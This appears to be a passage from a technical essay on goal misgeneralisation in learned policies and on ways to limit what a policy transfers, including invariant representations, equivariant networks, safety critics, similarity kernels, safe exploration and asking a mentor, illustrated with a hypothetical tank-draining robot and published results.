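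The agents' choices in these new mazes were fairly consistent. A model that gives each object a score for each agent, and assumes the agent tends to choose the object with the higher score, predicts about 90% of choices between pairs left out of the fitting, excluding near-ties. Shape usually influenced choices more than colour did, with crosses the strongest feature and black, the colour of the maze walls, the weakest. Preferences from early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and later on a cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it much less about the new one.

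Given this last result, a second round of training may fail to repair a policy. For example, if a robot first learns to open northern tanks and then practises on empty northern tanks, the second round may strengthen its reliance on "northern" and teach it little about "empty". Nobody has tested this on a robot, but the result suggests that corrective examples should lack the wrong feature.

To predict the choices, Brown and Young simulate how training changes ten numbers that stand for an agent's preferences. The simulation uses a fitted table M that records how far training on one feature raises the value of another. Write g for the features of the training goal and x for those of a new object. For an agent with one training goal, no distractor and no initial preferences, the model gives

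value of x / value of g = (x · Mg) / (g · Mg).

For an agent trained on a red cross, the published table gives a denominator of 12.57. The numerator is 7.87 for a blue cross and 3.10 for a red ring, so the ratios are 0.63 and 0.25. The model therefore predicts that the agent will usually prefer the blue cross, which has the right shape but the wrong colour.

Across all the agents, the model correctly identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. A version that used only the last stage of training was correct in 77.3%, so the earlier history evidently matters. A version that used every stage but ignored their order reached 87.1%, so order added little on average. These percentages come from the data used to fit the model, but its error on held-out training histories was almost the same (0.153 against 0.151). When only runs in which an agent reached one of the two objects are counted,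 accuracy drops to 79.0%, against 71.7% for the last-stage version.

The method is promising, but the fitted table probably applies only to agents much like these. They all used the same type of network and the same training algorithm in one kind of maze, and each training history was run only once. In a different maze, Langosco and colleagues found the opposite preference, for colour over shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

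### When more information makes a policy worse

In imitation learning, the misleading feature can be an effect of the action the policy is supposed to learn. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car that learns to brake from recordings of a human driver. The recordings show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Since braking lasts for a while, the light is on in most of the frames in which the driver is braking, and a policy can imitate the recordings well by braking when the light is on. When the policy drives by itself, the light stays off because nobody has pressed the brake, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. A policy trained without the dashboard in view has to learn from the road and drives better.

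That car is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also cite measurements from an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. The experiment used two policies with the same design, but only one also received the car's recent path as input.

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
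| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information was better at predicting what the demonstrator did but worse at driving. The collision counts varied a lot (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55), so their exact ratio means little, but the policy also did worse on the other driving measures. De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect in five simpler control tasks and games by adding the previous action to the policy's inputs. In Pong, the policy given the previous action again predicted held-out demonstrations better but earned less reward in play.

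In CoinRun, the two features stopped occurring together only when somebody moved the coin. In the driving case, this happens as soon as the policy starts driving, because the recent actions are then its own instead of a competent driver's. No test on recorded demonstrations can reveal the problem, however many recordings the designers hold back. To find it, they have to let the policy act, at first somewhere it can do no harm.

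A similar problem could arise on the industrial site. Suppose operators always switch on a warning beacon as they begin to drain a tank, and the robot learns from video of them. The rule "open the valve when the beacon is flashing" would fit the video very well, but it would not depend on whether anyone had approved the job.

### X-rays that reveal their hospital

The best-documented case outside games comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested the networks on other X-rays from both institutions and on X-rays from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without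 it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

A pneumonia-detection model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. This is probably because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one scores 0.861 on the combined set. A separate network correctly identified which of the two institutions an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture.

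The model read lungs about as well in Indiana as it had before. Its score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 because the first figure was inflated. Within Mount Sinai alone, where identifying the hospital doesn't help, the same model scored 0.805, and within the NIH alone it scored 0.733. A hospital that bought the model because of the 0.931 figure would have been misled.

A further experiment suggests that relying on the hospital can also make a model perform worse elsewhere. Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the model scored 0.739 on the training institutions and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training institutions but only 0.641 in Indiana. Anyone choosing between these models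 by their internal scores would have picked the one that did worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the pattern fits the explanation. Balancing the data removed the misleading feature for the same reason that moving the coin did, though it also lowered the internal test score.

Recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* covers six recent models tested both where they were developed and elsewhere. All six did worse elsewhere, though the overall declines were mostly slight. The largest declines were often in specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears. For example, a fracture detector trained on younger patients raised many more false alarms with older ones. Six models is a small sample, and changes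 in patients or equipment can lower a score even when a model doesn't rely on a wrong feature. Many developers don't test for such declines. *From promise to practice*, a review of AI in abdominal radiology, reports that fewer than 20% of more than 220 validation studies tested a model on outside data.

Outside testing can also miss misleading features that are the same everywhere. Zech and colleagues point out that patients with a collapsed lung have often been treated with a chest tube. A model could learn to detect the tube and pass tests at every hospital in the country. It would then fail on untreated patients in an emergency department. The tube, like the brake light, results from the decision the model is meant to help with. *Toward universal representations of the living* describes a similar risk for systems that warn of deteriorating patients. They can learn from how often staff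 order laboratory tests, which doctors order more of when they are already worried.

### Keeping several candidate goals

Balancing the data requires designers to know which features to separate. Another approach is to keep several goals that fit the data and choose among them later. De Haan and colleagues do this with features instead of goals. If a policy has n inputs, any of 2ⁿ sets of inputs might drive the expert's actions. They train one network that can act on any of these sets, then look for the right one, either by running the candidate policies and comparing their total reward or by asking the expert about states where the candidates disagree most. In two simple control tasks, running the candidates identified the right inputs within tens of episodes. Asking the expert also helped in those tasks but was ineffective in the Atari video games they tried.

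De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that these tests were easier than real driving. A follow-up paper, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), notes that the researchers had added the misleading feature to the test inputs. It deals only with policies that copy the previous action, but its method never requires the learner to act during training. Running the candidate policies to see which does best would be unacceptable for a drain valve, because the bad ones would drain full tanks.

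Stuart Armstrong's proposal, concept extrapolation, applies the idea to goals. Armstrong and colleagues tested it on CoinRun with an algorithm named ACE. The agent first trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without receiving any reward. ACE compared scenes from these levels with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training, and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A human looked at one typical image for each goal and picked the one for getting the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the chosen goal as the reward.

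| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

With only one answer from a human, the agent outperformed standard training by more than 12 percentage points. It also turned back for coins it had passed, so it was pursuing them. But it still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and part of its advantage may come from extra practice on levels with moved coins, which the standard agent never had. ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it finds candidate goals. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that ACE could scale to a full solution of goal mis-generalisation, but a result from one game with two candidate goals is weak support.

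Approvals would be harder because the robot's log fits 31 rules, and singling out one takes at least five yes-or-no answers. ACE also needs situations in which the features no longer occur together, and on a real site the first such situation may be the full northern tank itself. Its option of pursuing both goals is reasonable in CoinRun, where an agent can collect the coin and then go right, but makes little sense when one candidate rule approves an opening and another forbids it.

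For dangerous actions, it would be safer to require all the candidate rules to agree and to ask a human when they don't. Shah and colleagues mention this option but warn that it may be too conservative. The log's five conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the 31 rules agree only when all the conditions hold or none does. The robot would start out asking about the other 30 combinations, although each answer would eliminate some rules and make some later questions unnecessary. Even requiring unanimous agreement would not protect the river, because none of the 31 rules uses the drain's destination.

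## Building the limits into inputs and network structure

Corrective examples can repair a policy that has learned the wrong rule, but designers may not have any. Designers can also restrict what the policy can learn by withholding an input, building a network that has to treat certain situations alike, or putting safety judgements in a separate module. All three methods depend on the designers knowing which differences between situations matter.

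### A view centred on the robot

Suppose a valve handle is half a metre in front of the robot. A policy that receives map coordinates has to learn separately for each part of the site that it should reach forward. An agent-centred view removes this repetition by giving each object's position relative to the robot:

Δp = R(−θ)(p_object − p_robot).

Here p is a position on the map, θ is the robot's heading, and R(−θ) rotates the scene so that the robot always faces the same way. If the robot and everything it can see moved together to another part of the map, every Δp would stay the same, and so would the policy's response.

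Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, measured how changing an agent's view of a game affects its performance on unseen levels. They trained agents on five levels of each of three video games and tested them on 45 or 50 other levels. They changed the image in up to three ways: centring it on the avatar (the figure the agent controls), cropping it to the avatar's surroundings, and rotating it so the avatar always faced up.

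| Game | Wins on new levels, original view | Centred | Centred and cropped | Centred, cropped and rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelda | 0.4% | 1.0% | 5.2% | 22.0% |
| Solarfox | 49.0% | 86.1% | 90.7% | 86.4% |
| Boulderdash | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Centring accounted for most of the improvement in Solarfox, while agents in Zelda needed all three changes. Boulderdash agents rarely won even their training levels, so they had little to transfer. A change that helps in one game can also hurt in another. Rotation helped in Zelda, but without centring it cut the Solarfox win rate to 1.5%.

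Cropping a maintenance robot's view is risky because it would hide a crew working just outside the frame. An agent-centred view can help even without cropping. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) describes a control experiment in a simulated room, with a centred window large enough to show the whole room. It concludes that the centred frame, not the narrower view, improved generalisation.

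Recent work finds large gains when the policy receives a list of objects instead of a picture. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network on 13 Atari games, giving it either absolute or relative positions. On a scale where 1 is human level, the relative version scored 1.10 and the absolute version 0.54. When the researchers shifted all the coordinates without changing the scene, the absolute version lost 50% of its score and the relative version lost about 1%.

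The choice of reference object matters as much as the use of relative positions. In a chasing game, agents made 22.4 catches per episode with positions relative to the player and 20.7 with positions relative to the target. With positions relative to a fixed landmark they made 1.4, about as few as with absolute coordinates (1.8). The landmark version is also unaffected by shifts of the whole map, so that property alone doesn't explain the gain from using the player or target as the reference. Derstroff and colleagues chose the reference object by hand and assumed perfect object detection. They expect the advantage to shrink where the task depends on absolute position, as the approval at the river valve does.

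### When other inputs reveal a deleted feature

Deleting an input removes a feature only if the remaining inputs don't reveal it. Ye and colleagues found this in a simplified Zelda, where the key and door were always to the left in training and always to the right in the test. With the original view, agents won every training level and no test level. The researchers then rotated the picture to remove any notion of left, but at first the agents still memorised the way to go, because the avatar's image turned with the picture and its pixels showed the original direction. When the researchers replaced the avatar with a plain square, agents with the rotated view won 70.5% of test levels.

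The industrial site has many such clues. If the eastern fence is at 500 m on the map and the robot sees it 20 m to the east, the fence reveals that the robot is at 480 m, even if the robot isn't given map coordinates. Derstroff and colleagues see this as an advantage because fixed objects let an agent recover its position when a game requires it. But a robot could also use the fence to relearn the rule "open only on the north side", which its designers thought they had ruled out.

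### Training a network to ignore a feature

Designers can instead leave the revealing inputs in and train the network to ignore what they reveal. In adversarial feature removal, one part of the network, the encoder, turns the input into an internal summary. A second part uses the summary to do the task, and a third, the adversary, tries to guess the unwanted feature from it. The adversary learns to reduce its own error, L_adv, while the encoder learns to reduce

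L_task − λ L_adv.

Training therefore rewards the encoder for helping with the task and for making the adversary's guesses worse, and λ sets the balance between the two. If no possible adversary could do better than chance, the summary would contain no information about the feature, but in practice training defeats only one particular adversary.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used adversarial training to try to remove information about a writer's demographic group from a text classifier. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same summaries still recovered the information with accuracy substantially above chance. Elazar and Goldberg advise against relying on adversarial training for this purpose. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation,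 and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same failure with a simple logistic regression as the new classifier. It adds that removal is especially unreliable if the adversary is weak or the unwanted feature correlates with the answer. The robot's log meets the second condition, because map position and approval always went together.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses data from several environments, such as industrial sites, to learn a summary of the input from which the same final rule gives the best predictions in every environment. If northern tanks are empty at one site and full at another, a rule based on "north" can't be the best at both, so IRM should discard it. The exact problem is hard to solve, so researchers use approximations. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) finds that the most widely used one, IRMv1, doesn't reliably achieve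 the intended invariance and can still overfit to misleading features.

Careful comparisons have been disappointing for the whole family of methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets. Plain training, which pools all the data and minimises the average error, matched the best results on every dataset when carefully implemented. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained 7,402 networks to repeat the test for systems that combine inputs such as video and sound. The table gives average accuracy in settings not seen in training.

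| Task | Plain training | Adversarial method | Best specialised method | Trained on the target setting itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising kitchen actions (three inputs) | 63.0% | 65.9% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Diagnosing motor faults | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Judging sentiment | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

The motor task is the closest of the three to the maintenance robot's work, and the best method there gained more than 8 points over plain training. But the best method differed between tasks, and one that led several of the kitchen comparisons came last on motor faults, behind plain training. A designer with no data from the new site can't tell in advance which method to choose. Even the best method on motor faults scored more than 21 points below a network trained under the new motor conditions.

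Some invariant methods can also do worse than plain training. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) found this for several methods that had some unlabelled data from the target setting, on problems with strong misleading correlations. The paper suggests that methods which make inputs from different settings look alike may match the backgrounds and ignore the objects. Its own method avoids this matching and beat plain training by 38.9 percentage points on a bird-recognition test, so the general approach can still work if designers can collect a little target data.

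Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, help explain these mixed results. They study a simplified linear model with d input dimensions, of which k carry the stable relationship. They measure by γ how much the environments differ in their misleading features. Under certain conditions, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

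where |E| is the number of environments. Multiplying by |E| gives the total, which depends on γ but not on how many environments there are. Doubling γ cuts the total to a quarter, while doubling the number of equally different environments only spreads the same total more thinly. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the stable features. Twenty sites that all drain into treatment plants would therefore teach the robot nothing about where drains lead, and one site on a river might teach it a lot.

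Zhou and colleagues also show that a learner may fail to find the stable feature even with enough data. They construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find it but no fast algorithm can, assuming that a related problem is hard to solve. These are worst cases, and practical problems may be easier.

### Symmetries that the network cannot break

Training for invariance encourages a network to ignore a difference, whereas a suitable network structure can force it to. Let g be a change to the situation, such as moving to another valve or reflecting the scene in a mirror, and write g·s for the state s after that change. A policy is invariant to g if

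π(a | g·s) = π(a | s),

so that it chooses each action with the same probability before and after the change. It is equivariant if

π(g·a | g·s) = π(a | s),

so that its actions change along with the situation. A decision about whether to open a valve can be invariant to the valve's map position. The arm movement has to be equivariant to reflection, because a mirror-image valve turns the other way.

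van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, build equivariance into each layer of a network. Take their example of a cart that has to balance a pole by pushing left or right. Reflecting the scene reverses the sign of the pole's angle and swaps the two pushes. Suppose one layer multiplies the angle by 1 to score "left" and by 3 to score "right". Their method averages this layer with its mirrored version, which has multipliers of −3 and −1, and gets −1 for "left" and +1 for "right". A pole that leans to the right by some angle now receives the same score for "right" as a pole that leans equally far to the left receives for "left". The general formula for a layer with weights W is

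S(W) = (1/|G|) Σ_g K_g⁻¹ W L_g,

where G is the set of changes, L_g applies a change to the layer's inputs, and K_g applies it to the outputs. In the example, two free weights become one, because each multiplier must be the negative of the other. Training then adjusts only weights that respect the symmetry, and stacking such layers gives a network that respects it as a whole.

This guarantee is much stronger than that of adversarial training because it holds exactly, for every value of the free weights and in situations that never occurred in training. The networks of van der Pol and colleagues also learned faster than standard ones on three tasks: balancing the pole, catching prey in a grid world and playing Pong. In Pong they also did better than networks trained on reflected copies of the game, but in Breakout their advantage over a standard network was much smaller.

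The weakness is that the designer has to supply a real symmetry. The change must preserve the rewards and transition probabilities, which is the strictest condition for state abstraction (φ_model) applied to state-action pairs. If the symmetry is false, no amount of training data will correct the network, because it can't represent the correct answer.

### Dropping the symmetry where the world breaks it

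Real environments often have a symmetry that holds almost everywhere. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when a learner treats such a symmetry as exact. Each estimate of an action's value builds on estimates for later states, so an error in one place spreads to others. If δ is the largest error that the false symmetry causes in a single step, the error in the values can reach δ/(1 − β), where β is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With β = 0.99, that is 100 times δ.

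Their remedy is a gate λ(s, a) that makes the policy use an equivariant network where λ = 0 and an ordinary one where λ = 1. To train the gate, they have an equivariant model and an ordinary model each predict what happens next. Where the two predictions are unusually far apart, the gate learns to select the ordinary network. If it does so wherever the symmetry fails, the bound on the error falls to zero.

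In a grid world with rotational symmetry and obstacles that the state did not record, the strictly equivariant agent got worse quickly as the obstacles increased, while the gated agent continued to perform much better. On a simulated robot arm, strictly equivariant training became unstable or collapsed, while gated training remained stable. Strict equivariance did slightly better where the symmetry was nearly exact, as in a swimming task. The gated method also takes longer to train and helps little where exceptions are everywhere.

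The unrecorded obstacles resemble the missing drain destination at the industrial site. Suppose 99 of the site's 100 valves drain into the treatment plant and one drains into the river. Opening a valve to the plant earns 10 points, and opening the one to the river loses 10,000. The designers build in a symmetry that treats all valves as interchangeable. If the robot practises equally often on all 100, its network has to give every opening the average value, (99 × 10 − 10,000)/100 = −90.1 points, so the robot refuses to open any valve. If the robot never practises on the river valve, the network values every opening at 10 points, and the robot opens the river valve too. The same false symmetry can therefore cause either under-transfer or over-transfer, depending on the data.

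A learned gate would fix the first problem, because the agent in the grid world can find an obstacle by bumping into it. It would not fix the second, because the two predictions at the river begin to differ only after the robot has opened the valve and caused the spill. Someone who knows about the river has to set the gate by hand, or the robot has to practise in a simulation that includes the river. The gate also needs map position or the drain's destination as an input, even though the network for turning valves needs neither.

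Setting λ = 1 at the river valve passes the decision to the ordinary network, which has no training data from there, so the robot might still open the valve. For a dangerous action, the gate should instead make the robot ask its supervisor. If she approves, the robot can still use the equivariant network to turn the handle.

### Separate modules for skill and safety

A gate of this kind already separates the decision to open a valve from the skill of opening it. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) takes this separation further by training a safety critic, a network that estimates the chance of a future failure. The critic first learns in a setting where failures do little harm. Then, while the agent learns a new task, the critic blocks any action whose estimated risk exceeds a limit. If every action the agent considers exceeds the limit, the agent takes the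 least risky one.

The critic's estimate for action a in state s is

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) β E[Q_safe(s′, a′)],

where I(s) is 1 if the agent has already failed and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and β gives less weight to distant failures. The task's reward appears nowhere in the formula, so designers can change the task and keep the critic.

The experiments, all in simulation, gave good but limited results. A four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 m/s and then learned to walk at 0.4 m/s. It fell in about 5% of attempts with the critic and about three times as often without it. In a task of turning a cube in a robotic hand, the agent with the critic had the fewest drops, but the critic was sometimes too cautious, and the agent performed worse than one without a critic. Designers have some control over this caution through the risk limit. In a navigation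 task, an agent with a limit of 0.05 took a long route around two lava pits, and one with a limit of 0.2 went straight between them.

The safety guarantee of Srinivasan and colleagues assumes that the critic was trained on every state and action the new task will involve, and that a safe action is always available. The river valve violates the first assumption. A critic trained only on harmless drains would assign the valve a low risk, and the module's independence from the task would not prevent this error.

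Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, reuse several old policies. For each policy, they store successor features, which are the expected future totals of a few basic quantities. A new task gives these quantities new weights, so the agent can estimate an old policy's performance without running it. Suppose one old policy is expected to finish 3 jobs with 0.2 leaks, and another 2 jobs with 0.01 leaks. If each job earns 10 points and leaks don't count, the first policy scores 30 and the second 20. With a penalty of 100 points per leak, the first scores 10 and the second 19, so the second is better. The method recalculates the penalty for safety violations for each new task.

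In three simulations, this method generally had the fewest failures among the transfer methods tested. Ignoring the safety cost, or always giving it a weight of 1, led to more failures than estimating the weight. But Feng and colleagues assume that old and new tasks have the same dynamics, and their method handles only a fixed list of actions. It also needs the right basic quantities, because changing the weights can't separate the river from the treatment plant if "leaks" doesn't distinguish them.

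The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues is a more recent safety module of this kind. Designers should test any such module separately on every new task, because Slutzky and colleagues found that safe behaviour can transfer less well than skill.

These modules don't check whether the robot has permission to act. A safety critic could assign an empty tank the same low risk score regardless of the task or who ordered it, so the robot needs a third module for approvals that receives the task and the source of the order as inputs.

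### Driverless cars in new cities

Driverless taxis use a similar division of knowledge. Waymo, an American operator, uses the same driving system in all its cities, so what the system learns about cyclists or traffic lights in one city is available in the others. The company also maps each new area in detail before offering rides there, recording features such as lanes, kerbs and stop signs.

The operational design domain of a self-driving car is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive itself, which can include the area, types of road, weather and time of day. California requires companies to declare this domain and to certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside it. Even if a car's skill carries over to a new city, the car is not allowed to drive itself there until the state extends the approved area. In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles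 added large parts of the Bay Area and Southern California to Waymo's approved area.

A car restricted to an approved area can still break traffic rules there. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles because it could drive past stopped school buses with their lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 such cases since the start of the school year, several of them after a software update meant to fix the problem. American regulators had already opened an investigation after a similar incident in Atlanta.

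The ban on passing a stopped school bus applies in every American state, so it should carry over to every city. Waymo's cars were inside their approved areas, so no limit on location could have prevented the violations. It isn't clear that moving to new cities caused the fault, which may have existed from the start and appeared only when the cars encountered more school buses. Shared software let the same fault appear in two cities, but it also meant Waymo could send one correction to the whole fleet.

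## Limiting transfer by similarity and asking for help beyond it

A fixed boundary, such as the edge of Waymo's approved area, treats every place inside it alike. Designers can instead apply an approval only to situations similar enough to the one in which the supervisor gave it, and have the robot ask about the rest. The robot then needs a measure of similarity, and whoever sets it decides what the approval covers.

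### One length scale for each feature

A common measure is the squared-exponential kernel, a function that compares two situations x and x′ and returns a score between 0 and 1:

k(x, x′) = exp(−½ Σ_i ((x_i − x′_i) / ℓ_i)²).

Here x_i is the value of feature i, and ℓ_i is that feature's length scale. A difference much smaller than the length scale barely lowers the score, while a difference of several length scales brings it close to zero. The longer the length scale, the more of what is learned at one value of the feature carries over to other values.

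Suppose the supervisor has approved opening the drain valve on one empty tank. The designers set the length scale to 50 m for position and 0.1 for fill level, where 0 is empty and 1 is full. A valve 20 m away on another empty tank scores exp(−½ × 0.4²) = 0.92. If that second tank were half full, its fill level would differ from the first tank's by five length scales, and the score would fall to about 0.000003. If the robot may act on the approval wherever the score is at least 0.8, it can open valves on empty tanks up to 33 m away. It has to ask again about the original tank once that tank is more than about 7% full.

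The designers can treat the task and the person giving the order the same way, recording 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. With a length scale of 0.1, a single mismatch multiplies the score by exp(−50), or practically zero. The score is a product of one factor per feature, and no factor exceeds 1, so a perfect match on position can't make up for an order from the wrong person. Small differences also add up. If ten features each differ by half a length scale, the score is 0.29, while one such difference alone would leave it at 0.88.

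A wrong length scale can stop the robot from asking for help when it should. If someone enters 1 instead of 0.1 for fill level, the half-full tank scores 0.81 for similarity, and the robot drains it without asking.

### Extending a safe region step by step

Research on safe exploration uses Gaussian processes to let a robot widen its own permitted region. These statistical models use a kernel to predict an unknown quantity at unmeasured points and to estimate how uncertain each prediction is.

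Suppose a sensor measures a valve's safety margin, and any margin above zero is safe. Before measuring, the designers expect margins around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The robot then measures a margin of 2 at one valve, with no error. At the empty tank 20 m away, where k is 0.923, the model predicts a margin of 2k = 1.85 with a standard deviation of √(1 − k²) = 0.38. Two standard deviations below the prediction is still about 1.1, so the robot can treat that valve as safe. The measurement barely changes the prediction at the half-full tank, which stays near 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so the robot keeps away. By this test the safe region reaches about 42 m from the first valve, and the robot can extend it by measuring another valve inside it.

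*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) turns this idea into an algorithm called SafeMDP.

1. The designers supply a few starting states that they know are safe.
2. The Gaussian process gives each state s a lower bound l(s) and an upper bound u(s) on its safety value.
3. The algorithm adds a state s to the safe set if some state s′ already in the set satisfies l(s′) − L d(s, s′) ≥ h. Here d is distance, h is the lowest acceptable safety value, and L is the most that safety can change per unit of distance. If l(s′) is 3, h is 0 and L is 0.1 per metre, every state within 30 m qualifies.
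4. The robot may enter only those safe states that it can reach from the previous safe set and from which it can return through other safe states.
5. Among these, the algorithm looks for states where a good measurement would add new states to the set. The robot travels to the most uncertain one, measures it, and repeats the process from step 2.

If the assumptions hold, the designers can choose the probability that the robot never enters an unsafe state. The robot will also eventually explore everything it can safely reach, up to a set accuracy.

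Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a computer model of a 120 m by 70 m area of Martian terrain, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that a rover could enter but not leave. The length scales were 14.5 m. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without an unsafe move. A version that ignored the return path soon got stuck, and one that ignored slope drove over the crater's edge. A version that skipped step 5 stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same time.

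This method suits slopes because a rover can measure a gentle slope before it meets a steep one. It does not suit a drain valve, where there is no similar warning before a spill. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that safe exploration is impossible without prior knowledge if safety can change abruptly from one state to the next.

### When the safety guarantee depends on a guess

SafeMDP extends an earlier algorithm, SafeOpt, which searches for good settings of a machine or a medical treatment while avoiding harmful ones. SafeOpt is a Bayesian optimisation method, and engineers often use such methods on real equipment. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 hardware studies that used Bayesian optimisation.

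SafeOpt's guarantee depends on how wide a margin of uncertainty it allows around each prediction. The theory gives a formula for the width, but Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, such as two standard deviations. (The rover test also used one.) They generated 100 random functions and 10,000 sets of measurements for each. Even though the model had the correct kernel and length scale, the true function fell outside the two-standard-deviation margin in 27% of the sets on average, and the rate varied greatly between functions. When they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting.

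Using the proper formula restores the guarantee, but it requires a bound on the RKHS norm, which measures how complicated the true function is relative to the kernel. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a later summary of this work, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that engineers currently can't derive such a bound from what they usually know about a machine. The researchers' alternative bases safety only on L and a bound on the measurement noise. Engineers can often work out L from physics or accurate simulations. For example, the width of a drain pipe limits how fast a tank can empty.

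Estimating these quantities from data is harder, because collecting the data already requires safe trials. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) gives a method that estimates the norm during the search and still has a proven guarantee, but notes that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Another approach, used in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023), is to tolerate some failures. In one test, its method kept the share of unsafe trials below a 30% target whatever kernel width the researchers assumed. That target might be acceptable for a slipping grip but not for spills into a river.

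### Asking a mentor

A human can provide information that no sensor can, such as whether an approval still holds. Plaut and colleagues, who gave the X-ray example in their work on irreversible mistakes, study an agent that learns only by asking a mentor. The mentor responds by showing the agent what to do in the current state.

Their main assumption, local generalisation, is that an action the mentor considers safe in one state is probably also safe in a similar one. Formally, there is a constant L such that for all states s and s′ and every time step t,

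|μ_t(s, π^m(s)) − μ_t(s, π^m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

Here π^m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, μ_t(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t after taking action a in s, and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states. An agent that reuses in s the advice it received in s′ therefore increases its risk by at most L times that distance. If L is 0.01 and the distance is 0.05, the added risk is at most 0.05 percentage points. The same advice has to work in both states, but the states don't have to be equally dangerous, as they would for SafeMDP.

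The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that proposes an action in each state. It also keeps a list of unfamiliar states in which it has asked a mentor for help, with the mentor's action in each. Before acting, it finds the nearest listed state in which the mentor took the proposed action. If that state is more than a set distance ε away, the agent asks for help, copies the mentor's action and adds the state and action to the list. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also occasionally asks for help at random so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

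Familiarity therefore depends on the action as well as the state. Suppose the robot has asked for help at twenty full tanks and the supervisor has left every valve shut. At a twenty-first full tank, leaving the valve shut is familiar, but opening it isn't, because the list contains no nearby state in which she opened one. This rule is sensible for approvals because a series of refusals never counts as experience with opening valves.

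Plaut and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the agent asks less and less often and still performs nearly as well as the mentor. They measure performance by regret, the difference between the total rewards that the mentor and the agent could expect from the same starting state. Over T time steps, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

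where n is the number of dimensions in the description of a state. The exponent is below 1, so the average regret per step and the share of steps with a question both approach zero as T grows.

To get this result, they first show that the agent's total added risk of catastrophe approaches zero. A small average risk per step would not be enough, because a robot with a 0.01% chance of catastrophe at each step has a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in 10,000 steps.

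### The number of questions grows with the number of features

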